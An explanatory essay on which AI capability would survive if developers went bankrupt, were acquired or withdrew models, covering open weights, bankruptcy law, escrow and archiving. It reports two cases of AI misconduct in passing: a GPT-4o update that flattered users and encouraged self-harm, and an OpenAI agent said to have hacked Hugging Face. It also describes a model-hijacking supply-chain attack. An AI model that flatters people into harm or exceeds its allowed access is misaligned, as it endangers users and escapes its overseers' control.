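# Open-weight and local AI models as the capability left if large developers fail or are acquired

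## Open-weight models and what could outlast their developers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. A person with the weights and suitable software can run the model without the developer's help. Most people instead send requests to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which keeps the weights to itself and runs the model on computers it controls. If that company went bankrupt, or a government ordered it to withdraw a model, its customers would lose access, while people who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it. How useful that would be depends on what the downloaded models can do, who can run them, and whether anyone keeps making new ones.

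As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

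### Weights, training and inference

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, or parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

Training sets the values of a model's weights. An algorithm runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

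Inference is the use of a finished model. The software passes the user's text through the network, and the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, without changing the weights. A single request takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took. Training, the expensive part, is over before the first user arrives, and it leaves behind a set of files that don't wear out. The model doesn't learn from use, so unless someone trains it further, its only information about events after its training is what users provide.

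The weights are also only part of the product people are used to. Bengio and colleagues point out that ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Someone who downloads only the weights has to find or build the other parts, or do without them.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Developers share models to varying degrees, three of which matter here. With a closed model, users can send requests but can't download the weights. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, they can download the weights but usually not the training data or the full training recipe. A fully open model also includes the data and code.

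People often call all downloadable models "open source", but most do not meet the standard definition, which is kept by the Open Source Initiative. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against it and found that none included the required information about training data. Mozilla cites a Swiss national model as an example of a fully open one. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

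*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise definition of a fully open model. It treats training as a graph in which the nodes are artefacts, such as raw text, training examples or a model's weights, and the arrows are computations that turn some artefacts into others. A model is fully open (the paper adds "and sovereign") if every node and arrow upstream of its weights is public and free of proprietary dependencies, so that anyone with enough computing power could start from the raw text and produce a comparable model. An open-weight release provides only the final node, which is enough for using the model or adapting it a little but much less useful for rebuilding it with different data or a different architecture.

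### Three ways of running an open-weight model

"Running an open-weight model" can mean three quite different arrangements, and they don't depend on the same companies.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Whose closure would interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service, for comparison | The developer | The developer |
| Open weights through a third-party host | The host | The host, until the user finds another |
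| Open weights on rented servers | The user, on a cloud company's hardware | The cloud company, until the user moves the files |
| Open weights on the user's own machine | The user | None, though the hardware will fail in the end |

People can run open-weight models on their own hardware, from a laptop to a company's server room. In Pluralistic's *The AI that we'll have after AI* (2025), Cory Doctorow reported running several small models, for jobs like transcription, on a laptop without a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. The strongest open-weight models need far more hardware, which is why third-party hosts, companies that run other developers' models and sell access to them, matter so much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice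 what OpenAI's service for programmers had handled at the end of March.

A host can stop serving a model even when its weights are public. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) compared 21 hosted open-weight models for use in a scientific web service, and two disappeared from their hosts before the study ended. A third stopped responding during repeated trials. Unlike customers of a closed service, the researchers could arrange a fallback. They chose a model from Alibaba's Qwen family partly because all three research facilities available to them served one, so they could switch to another provider if one dropped out.

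### Two clinics on the morning after

Suppose two small clinics use language models to turn consultation notes into referral letters. One pays for a closed service, and the other runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own computer. Then the developers of both models shut down.

In the first clinic, every request now fails. The closest recorded parallel is the retirement of a closed model by its developer. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected thousands of code changes in which programmers moved their applications off retired models. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shut-off date, and the median change came 39 days after it. A late move didn't always mean that an application had broken, since Kim's coders classed only 40% of the late moves they checked by hand as repairs to something in use. But some applications failed without showing it, which would be worse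 for a clinic than an error message. One, meant to identify dog breeds, answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

The repair may be small if an application only sent instructions to the model. The median fix in those cases added six lines of code. The median was nearly 700 lines where programmers had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own examples), because the tuned version was useless without the base model. If the clinic had tuned its model on years of its own letters, it would have to repeat that work on another model.

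A developer's bankruptcy would be more disruptive than a model's retirement. The developers in Kim's study mostly gave between two months and a year of notice before retiring a model, and roughly seven in ten of the applications with a known destination stayed with the same company, usually on the model's successor. Only 8% changed company. A bankrupt developer might give little notice and would have no successor to offer, so the first clinic would have to switch to another company's model, as few in the study did.

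In the second clinic, the computer still writes letters as it did the day before. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, refers to this property when it describes open models as a base that providers can't change or deprecate. The losses take longer to show. Nobody will fix the flaws users find, and there will be no next version. Two years later, there are new drugs and referral rules that were not in the model's training data. Staff can paste the new guidance into each request or pay someone to train the model further, but they can't have the better model that the developer would have released by then.

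### Residual capability

Residual capability is what people can still do with AI after one or more developers have stopped operating or withdrawn their models. The term is definite only when it specifies which developers have stopped, how much time has passed, and which people are meant, including their money, hardware and skill. The second clinic still has nearly all its capability on the first morning, but noticeably less after two years. Closed services also count as long as some are still running, so open-weight models are only part of what would be left, and in some circumstances a small part.

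When someone says that open-weight AI "would persist", they could mean any of four claims:

1. Copies of the models remain obtainable.
2. People can afford to run them.
3. The models can do work, or harm, that matters.
4. Someone keeps training successors and publishing their weights.

A model can be free to download and still be too large for most people to run. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads ever made and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to Hugging Face figures cited in a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). These figures understate how much people use the large models, because a host needs only one copy to serve many customers, but they are a fair guide to what people have at home. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*,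 Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect the danger of misuse from lowered barriers to lie mainly with well-resourced attackers, because the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and adapt.

A model can also be cheap to run but of little value. Doctorow describes a voice assistant, on a chip costing a few dollars, that answers questions about a dishwasher. It would survive almost any catastrophe in the AI industry, but people aren't worried about losing it. How capable a model must be to matter depends on its use. Drafting a referral letter requires little capability. AISI, which is concerned with harm, sets a much higher standard and tests whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

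### Frozen and growing capability

The first three claims are about models that already exist. If they hold and the fourth fails, the best model people can download will remain the best one released before releases stopped.

People can still improve a frozen model by fine-tuning its weights, writing faster software for it and connecting it to better tools. Doctorow thinks there is a lot of room for such improvement, arguing that American companies had little reason to make their models efficient while investors rewarded heavy spending. He may well be right about the cost of running a given model, but it is much less clear that such work could make the model substantially more capable. Lin and colleagues expect an organisation that builds on other people's weights to hit a "dead end" if releases cease. It could train its last model further, but changing the mix of pre-training data or the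 architecture would require materials that the original developer never published.

The fourth claim must hold, along with the other three, for capability to keep growing through new models that overtake old ones and that people outside the developer can get and use. New models would not help the clinic if nobody could afford to run them.

Counting new releases is a poor test of the fourth claim. According to the same Hugging Face figures, most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips. Exceptions included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing, there would be no new Chinese models to adapt for much of the output now counted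 as American.

The disadvantage of relying on a frozen model also depends on the rest of the industry. Users fall further behind every month if closed developers keep advancing, but not if the whole industry has stopped.

### Four cases

Developers can drop out in several ways, which put different claims under strain. Four cases cover most of the ground.

If one large closed developer becomes insolvent while its rivals continue, its customers can switch to other closed services or to open-weight models. This hardly affects the four claims, unless the company also published weights.

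In a **crash**, investors stop funding AI across the industry, and many developers close or shrink at about the same time. Doctorow, who describes this scenario, wrote that he would not be surprised if none of the giant models stayed online, and that what remained would be cheap GPUs, skilled people out of work, and open models. His revenue figure is now out of date. In October 2025 he put the entire industry's revenue at $45 billion a year and called even that inflated, but by August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic alone at an annual rate of more than $65 billion. The newer figure is relevant to how likely a crash is, but it doesn't settle what would be left after one. The doubtful claims there are the second and the fourth, about who would pay to run the models and who would pay to train more.

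**Buyout.** If a company buys a developer of open-weight models and stops releasing new ones, people keep the copies they already have, so only the fourth claim is at risk. The same claim is at risk if a developer decides on its own to keep its next model closed or attach a stricter licence to it. Acquisitions can also lead suppliers to withdraw closed models. After SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop providing its models to Cursor, with a proposed shut-off date of 12 November 2026, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms.

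A government can order a model off the market. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both off for every customer, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The models came back after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic's finances were sound, but one letter to the company was enough to make its customers lose the models at once. To have the same effect, an order against an open-weight model would have to reach every host that serves it and everyone who has kept a copy.

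## What happens to closed models when a developer fails or is bought

A closed model's weights, like an open model's, would still exist after its developer filed for bankruptcy. But only the developer, and perhaps a partner or two, would have them, so whether the model remained available would depend on who ended up with the right to run it and whether they wanted to.

### How exposed the large developers are

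OpenAI's finances look weaker than those of its main rival, Anthropic. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information and the Financial Times. In the third quarter it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares. Loss figures vary a lot with what they include. For 2025, TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives a loss of $21 billion, while Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) gives $38.5 billion, based on audited accounts. OpenAI has also given investors more time in a $20 billion funding round it is trying to close, which would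 cover a little over five months at the 2026 rate of burn.

OpenAI had been seeking a larger round, of $30 billion, in September, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026), and one adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients was interested. In *OpenAI's doom loop*, Blakeley (2026) partly blames Chinese competition, rising debt and threats to data centre construction, which affect the whole market. Unlike OpenAI's own overspending, these problems would also hurt its rivals and leave fewer companies able to buy it.

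Confidence that the large developers will survive rests on their revenue. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027, to about $105 billion, but it is raising money, and this autumn it had to give investors an annualised revenue figure nearly $20 billion below the one it had given a month earlier. The evidence for Anthropic is better. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year before, and an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit the previous quarter. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before its stock-market listing in November, which raised $81 billion or more than $100 billion, depending on the report. Its first prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion in six months, but this was mostly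 an accounting adjustment for the company's rising valuation, according to a Register article quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026).

Anthropic's weak point is its spending commitments, which total about $895 billion, mostly for computing. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI's plans are on the same scale. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found that OpenAI had raised its own compute estimate by more than $250 billion in five months. Both companies need sales to keep growing very fast, but for now OpenAI depends on new investment to cover its losses and Anthropic mostly doesn't. Nothing in these figures suggests that either company will close within months.

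### What the bankrupt company owns

A large American developer that ran out of money would probably file under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. (Under Chapter 7, a trustee usually shuts the business and sells what is left.) The filing creates an estate, a legal pool of everything the company owns, from which creditors seek payment.

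A bankruptcy estate gets only the rights that the company already had. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, applies this rule, section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code, to a business that has fine-tuned somebody else's closed model and to one that only sends requests to somebody else's service. Either may have little to sell, because the valuable part belongs to a supplier who can refuse to deal with a new owner. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* describes how courts disagree about whether the bankrupt company can even keep its licence from the supplier. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, a company can't keep a licence that it would need permission to transfer, even if it has no plan to transfer it. The First Circuit lets the company keep the licence if it intends to continue using it.

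Chafetz and colleagues deliberately leave out companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that both develop and provide their own models. These companies should have much clearer title to the weights because they trained them. But no developer of that size has been through bankruptcy, and the best-known earlier AI case, Builder.ai's in June 2025, settled little about who owns the weights because it was largely about allegations that the company had exaggerated its AI.

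Baker Donelson expects the law to protect weights as trade secrets, if it protects them at all. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and it stays protected only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A distressed company that lays off its security staff to save money may therefore weaken its legal claim to the weights, its most valuable asset.

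Training data also creates legal risk for a buyer. Suppose the developer trained its model on a licensed news archive, and the publisher cancels the licence when the developer files for bankruptcy. Courts haven't decided whether the model is still lawful to use, according to Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*. A buyer could also face copyright claims. The court can free it from claims about what the seller did, but probably not from claims about what the buyer does with the model afterwards. This risk would lower the price and favour buyers who are already fighting such lawsuits over their own models, because one more would make little difference to them.

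### A sale in progress: Character.AI

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows an estate to sell assets with the court's approval, often "free and clear" of the seller's debts. The clearest AI example so far is Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company that investors valued at $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, owing more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company had faced lawsuits over harm to young users, but it said its business would have been unsustainable even without them, as *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reported. It kept the chatbots running while it looked for a buyer and warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if it received no suitable bid.

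The company set out the court-approved timetable on its blog, in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and the later steps have followed it closely:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 October | The company files for Chapter 11 |
| 13 October | Disney signs the opening ("stalking horse") bid, $20 million for a licence to some of the technology |
| 4 November | The court approves the bidding rules |
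| 14 November | The company names an opening bidder for the app and its users' data, at $10 million |
| 18 and 24 November | Deadlines for objections to the sale and for bids |
| 1 December | Auction |
| 7–8 December | Hearing on whether to approve the sales, first planned for 3–4 December |
| About 31 December | Expected completion |

A stalking horse is a bidder who agrees a price before the auction, which sets a minimum for other bids. In this auction, the app's price rose far above that minimum. The winner, a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, bid more than $32 million for the platform, the brand and the AI models, according to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in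 bankruptcy auction* (2026). Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reported that the winner's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, was named only because the judge insisted.

Disney bid instead for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to certain intellectual property and for some of the company's legal claims, but not for the app. If nobody else had bid for the app, the chatbots would have closed even though Disney was licensing part of the technology. A buyer at a bankruptcy auction may want only the patents, data, engineers or chips, and has no general duty to keep the service running.

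Most of the dispute has been over users' conversations. Section 363 restricts the sale of personal information in breach of the seller's own privacy policy, and 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine protections that states had asked for in October. The company has since said that it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data to the buyer. A buyer can still get the weights, but may not get much of the data that made the business attractive. The contract also transfers everything "as is", so a buyer has little recourse if the models turn out to have legal problems.

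If the judge approves, a closed service will have passed to a new owner in under three months without shutting down. A frontier developer may be harder to sell. The sum that bought Character.AI's platform would cover about six hours of OpenAI's cash burn, so very few organisations could take on OpenAI as it is now. The possible buyers would be other technology giants, governments or groups of investors, and a purchase by a technology giant would invite scrutiny from competition authorities.

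A buyer might not have to take on all of a failed developer's commitments. Section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company reject contracts it no longer wants, including agreements to buy computing years ahead. The suppliers then have a claim against the estate, usually for much less than they expected. A buyer could therefore acquire the weights and enough servers to run them, and leave behind hundreds of billions of dollars of commitments. That would be terrible for the data-centre companies, but it would make the existing models more likely to survive. It would not help develop the next model, which much of that computing was meant for.

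### What customers keep

A bankrupt company can also reject licences it granted. If the licence covers "intellectual property" as the Code defines it, section 365(n) lets the customer keep its existing rights and go on paying royalties. The definition includes trade secrets, so Baker Donelson thinks a licence to secret model weights probably qualifies. A sale under section 363 generally can't take this right away either.

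This protects only customers who have such a licence. The clinic that relied on a closed service doesn't have one. It paid only for access, and Baker Donelson warns that a contract for access may fall outside section 365(n). The clinic could still rely on *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2019 that rejecting a contract breaches it but doesn't cancel rights already granted. But a right to use the service would help little if nobody was running the servers. In practice the clinic would have a claim for damages, alongside the company's other creditors.

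Even a customer with the weights on its own machines would keep only the right to use the version it already had, because Section 365(n) doesn't oblige the bankrupt company to supply updates or support.

**Escrow** lets a customer obtain model weights that aren't on its own machines. The developer deposits a copy with an independent agent, who must release it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the service stopping. Software buyers have used escrow for source code for decades, and Baker Donelson reports that escrow of model weights is gaining ground as more AI suppliers fail. If the contract also grants a licence to run the model, the customer has rights that section 365(n) can protect.

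A released copy may be two updates out of date. To run it, the customer needs hardware, people who know how to serve a large model, and the surrounding software (filters, search, tools), which the deposit may not include. Spencer Fane points out that the Bankruptcy Code limits clauses that take effect because of a company's insolvency, so a clause that releases the weights when service stops is probably safer than one that releases them when the developer files for bankruptcy. The developer also has to agree to the deposit. A small company selling a specialised model to a hospital might agree, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI depositing its best model for an ordinary customer, given how valuable it would be to a thief.

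Neither tool would have helped Anthropic's customers during the export-control order of June 2026, which cut off their access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June to 1 July. Export controls also bind escrow agents, so an agent could not lawfully have given the weights to the foreign customers the order was meant to exclude. The models came back in under three weeks because the files, servers and staff were still in place. In a bankruptcy, export controls could also reduce the number of possible buyers, since a government that bars foreigners from using a model is unlikely to let them buy it.

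### Partners who already have rights to the model

Creditors usually recover more if somebody buys the model. The money spent on training is already gone, and a working service with paying customers is worth more than second-hand chips. A lender owed billions would therefore rather have the estate pay to keep the model running for a few months than lose the customers.

The developer's cloud partner may be able to keep selling its models without winning an auction. Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and it already sells them through its own cloud service, Azure. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would have a strong argument for keeping those rights under section 365(n). It also has the servers, staff and customers to use them. A company that buys OpenAI's models through Azure might see little change at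 first. The details would depend on the full contract, which a judge might have to interpret.

Other cloud arrangements are less certain. Amazon and Google both offer Anthropic's models on their clouds, but only the contracts could show whether they have a lasting licence to the weights or just permission to resell the service. Anyone relying on a closed model through a cloud company would do well to ask which of these the company has before the developer gets into trouble.

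### Takeovers in all but name

A model can also disappear from public view while another company keeps its technology. This happened to three start-ups in 2024. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi, and paid to license its models. Amazon did much the same with Adept, which was building AI to operate office software. Then Google hired Character.AI's two founders and licensed its technology. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) describes the Google deal as an unusual way of acquiring a company.

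In these deals the large firm got the people and the right to use the models, and the start-up kept the rest. Character.AI said at the time that it would make more use of other developers' models. Two years later it was bankrupt. Google's licence covered the technology as it was in 2024, so that technology could well outlast the company whatever the judge decides in December. That would help Google but not Character.AI's users, who never had any right to what Google does with the technology.

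The capability survived, but no one was obliged any longer to give the public access to it. A buyer of a frontier developer could do the same on a larger scale by keeping the best models for its own products and closing the service to outside customers. Bankruptcy law would not apply, because this would be a change of strategy by a solvent owner.

### When no buyer comes

Embodied, an American company, sold Moxie, an $800 robot that talked with children. The robot needed a language model in the cloud and Embodied's own servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024 the company told owners that a funding round had fallen through and that it was closing, so parents had to explain to small children why their robot would stop talking.

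Engineers from Embodied then produced OpenMoxie, a free replacement for the company's server that owners could run on a home computer. The robot first needed an update from Embodied's servers, so owners who didn't get it before those servers shut down couldn't switch to OpenMoxie.

Moxie, sometimes cited as a dead product rescued by local AI, is only a partial example. The replacement software took over Embodied's part of the system, but in its early form it still sent the conversation to OpenAI, through an account the owner paid for. The robot survived because another closed service was still running. In an industry-wide crash, its owner would also have needed an open-weight model and some skill to connect it.

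### Promises to keep old weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. Closed models usually disappear when their developer retires them, and under this promise a retired model could be made available again years later. But Anthropic doesn't have to let anyone use the stored weights, and their preservation would no longer be guaranteed if a bankruptcy ended the company.

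If someone took over Anthropic by buying its shares, its policies would stay in place, but the new owner could change them. Anthropic has made such a takeover difficult. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an independent trust that elects most of the board and a company owned by the founders that has 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. A hostile bidder could therefore buy many shares without gaining control of the weights.

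A bankruptcy sale would bypass much of this. The buyer would take the weights as an asset and owe only the obligations it had agreed to take on. The 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company, is a discouraging parallel. Baker Donelson notes that the court looked to the formal privacy policy in force on the day of filing and gave no such weight to the company's past statements on its website. The Bankruptcy Code has a section that protects customers' personal information but none that protects a public promise to archive a model, so such a promise would probably survive only if the judge or the creditors made it a condition of the sale, or if the buyer chose to keep it.

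A developer that wanted its promise to outlast the company could deposit copies of its models with an independent archive while it was still solvent, under a contract giving the archive its own rights. This would be a form of escrow with the archive, instead of a customer, as the beneficiary.

### Could a failing developer publish its weights, or lose them?

The law discourages a failing developer from publishing the weights of a frontier model, and the suggestion that one would do so is conjecture. After a bankruptcy filing, the weights belong to the estate, whose managers have to get what they can for the creditors. Publication would destroy the trade secret and most of the sale price. Embodied could release its server software because hardly anyone would have paid for it. A founder might publish the weights just before filing, and no court could then recall the files, but directors who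 did this would risk a lawsuit. Developers who think their best models are dangerous would have another reason not to publish them.

A leak is more plausible. Layoffs can leave angry people with access to company systems, and a company short of cash may cut its security budget. However, no leak of weights is known from the Character.AI, Builder.ai or Embodied cases, so the link between insolvency and leaks is also a guess. Weights can also leak from a solvent company. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had given only to approved researchers, appeared on public file-sharing networks within about a week.

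The models people care about most seem least likely to be lost outright. Several parties would want a current frontier model, and storing a few terabytes on a commercial cloud costs roughly a hundred dollars a month. The models at risk are retired ones that no bidder asks for, which could be lost if someone forgets to keep paying for their storage.

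## Whether copies of open-weight models stay available

A developer can't take an open-weight model back once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have deleted its own download page but would have had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

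A weight file doesn't expire, needs no password and works without contacting the developer, and the software that reads it usually comes from someone else. Developers would find it as hard to impose corrections as to recall copies. Tse and colleagues point out that an update to an open-weight model helps only users who choose to install it.

This also makes open-weight models easy to archive. The project described in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) collects text from historically important models. It mostly samples closed models while they are still running, because it can store an open model's weights and generate the text later. It missed the original GPT-3, which its researchers consider "probably lost forever", although OpenAI may well have a copy that outsiders can't use. The same problem affects medical research, which relies heavily on closed services. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility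 Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in papers and found that 41.6% involved a model with a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication.

People keep running old open-weight models. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked servers left reachable from the internet that were running Ollama, a free program for using models on one's own hardware. Llama 3 and Mistral, already old by then, appeared on 360 of the 362 days. A typical server address was visible for only five days, so these models persisted because many people had them, even as individual machines came and went. The study identified models only by name, which doesn't prove which file a server had.

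### Finding a copy that works

A clinic that runs its own model might lose it to a disk failure two years after the model's developer closed. Thousands of other people may still have the weights, but the clinic needs a copy its staff can find, trust and run.

People looking for a copy of a model would probably start with Hugging Face. *Models Are Codes* (2024) compared fifteen model-sharing sites in July 2024 and found that Hugging Face was the largest, with 752,269 models. By August 2026 it had almost 2.96 million public repositories, each holding the files published under one model's name, according to 观察者网's *中国正在赢模型，美国仍掌握“货架* (2026). Chinese developers often publish both there and on Alibaba's ModelScope, a large Chinese platform, so their models have official copies in both China and the United States.

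A model's page can stay online even when new users can no longer download the model from it. Some developers "gate" their models, so users must request access before downloading. If the developer approved requests by hand, nobody will answer them after it closes. The clinic would then need a mirror, which is a copy someone else has put online.

A mirror has to include every file needed to run the model. A large model's weights are usually split across dozens of files, and they come with a configuration file that describes the network and a tokeniser that converts text into the units the model works with. The weights are nearly useless without the right tokeniser.

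**Genuine copies.** The clinic can check that a mirror matches the original by using a checksum, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. If the clinic saved the original checksums, it can tell within minutes whether weights from a stranger match the original. The saved checksums have to come from a trustworthy source, because someone who can replace the model on a website may also be able to replace the checksum beside it. Break-ins at the platform are a real possibility, as OpenUK, an open-technology organisation, records that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in 2026.

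Checksums are less helpful for altered copies. Volunteers often publish quantised versions, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. A quantised file has a different checksum from the original, so the clinic would need to trust the volunteer or repeat the conversion from the original weights.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after a developer deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the same name. They could then publish a different model at the old address, and software that fetches models by name would download it automatically. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could use this to run code on the victim's system. The researchers demonstrated the attack against Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms, according to OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google,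 Microsoft Products*. A developer that deletes its accounts as it closes could therefore make its models more dangerous to download. The recommended defence is to specify an exact version of the model and keep a copy in storage the user controls.

**Software.** The clinic also needs a program that can still open the files. *Bolo* (2026) ran the official example code for Hugging Face models with above-average downloads and found that many failed, often because the code needed software packages that nobody had listed. A programmer can usually fix that, but a clinic without one may not be able to run the model. File formats also change. In August 2023 llama.cpp, the program behind many tools for local models, adopted a new format, and its later versions couldn't open the old files. Users had to convert their files with a script the project supplied or keep an old version of the program. It makes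 sense to archive the software alongside the weights.

The largest open-weight models now have a trillion parameters or more. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Downloading it at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours.

Distributing the files costs far more than keeping them. If 10,000 people each download a terabyte, the host sends 10 million gigabytes, which costs $500,000 at five cents a gigabyte, a fairly typical bulk price at a large cloud company. Some providers charge much less. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent also reduce the host's load by having downloaders send pieces of the file to one another, but at least one person with a complete copy has to stay connected. People may lose interest in a model before then and stop sharing it. In its spring review of open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026)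 reports that engagement with a model usually peaks just after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

### How often models vanish

Few people have measured whether copies of open-weight models stay available. The most direct figure comes from *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), which catalogued 52,227 repositories of language models. By the end of the study, 95 of them (0.2%) were no longer accessible. Some owners may only have renamed their repositories, and other people may have had copies of the rest, so fewer models were probably lost. But the figure covers only the study period, and losses would build up over several years.

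Larger studies of Hugging Face reveal little about how often models disappear, because they tend to cover only models that still exist. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used the platform's internal download records but kept only models that were public when the researchers collected their data. It would therefore omit a model that its owner had deleted a year earlier, even if that model had been popular.

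Few users would notice if most repositories disappeared. *Learning From the Best* (2026) started with 2,669,509 public repositories in February 2026 and kept 66,909 after removing duplicates and models less than six months old, then those smaller than 300 mebibytes or with fewer than two "likes". Downloads are concentrated in even fewer models. Hugging Face's review found that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of the total.

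Popular models are therefore very unlikely to disappear. People have made more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Some of these are complete models, while others contain only the changes and need the original weights to work. Download counts also exaggerate the number of copies, since automated systems fetch the same small models repeatedly. The main risk is to specialised models with few users, such as one that a hospital tuned for its own language and record system. The only public copy may be in one person's account.

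Hosted services drop models much faster than storage platforms lose them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) used fifteen models through a hosted service between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and by 17 August the service had dropped ten of them. If a dropped model has open weights, researchers can still download it and run it elsewhere, so its removal is poor evidence that the weights have become hard to get.

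### Three withdrawn models

Developers have sometimes tried to pull back weights that were already circulating. Three well-known cases turned out rather differently for users.

Meta had plenty of money and lawyers but couldn't stop copies of its first LLaMA model from circulating after the weights leaked. It had announced the model on 24 February 2023 under a research-only licence, as OpenUK recounts. By 3 March the leaked weights were on BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them, and some of those pages came down, but the file-sharing copies kept circulating. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published the first version of llama.cpp, which ran LLaMA on a laptop.

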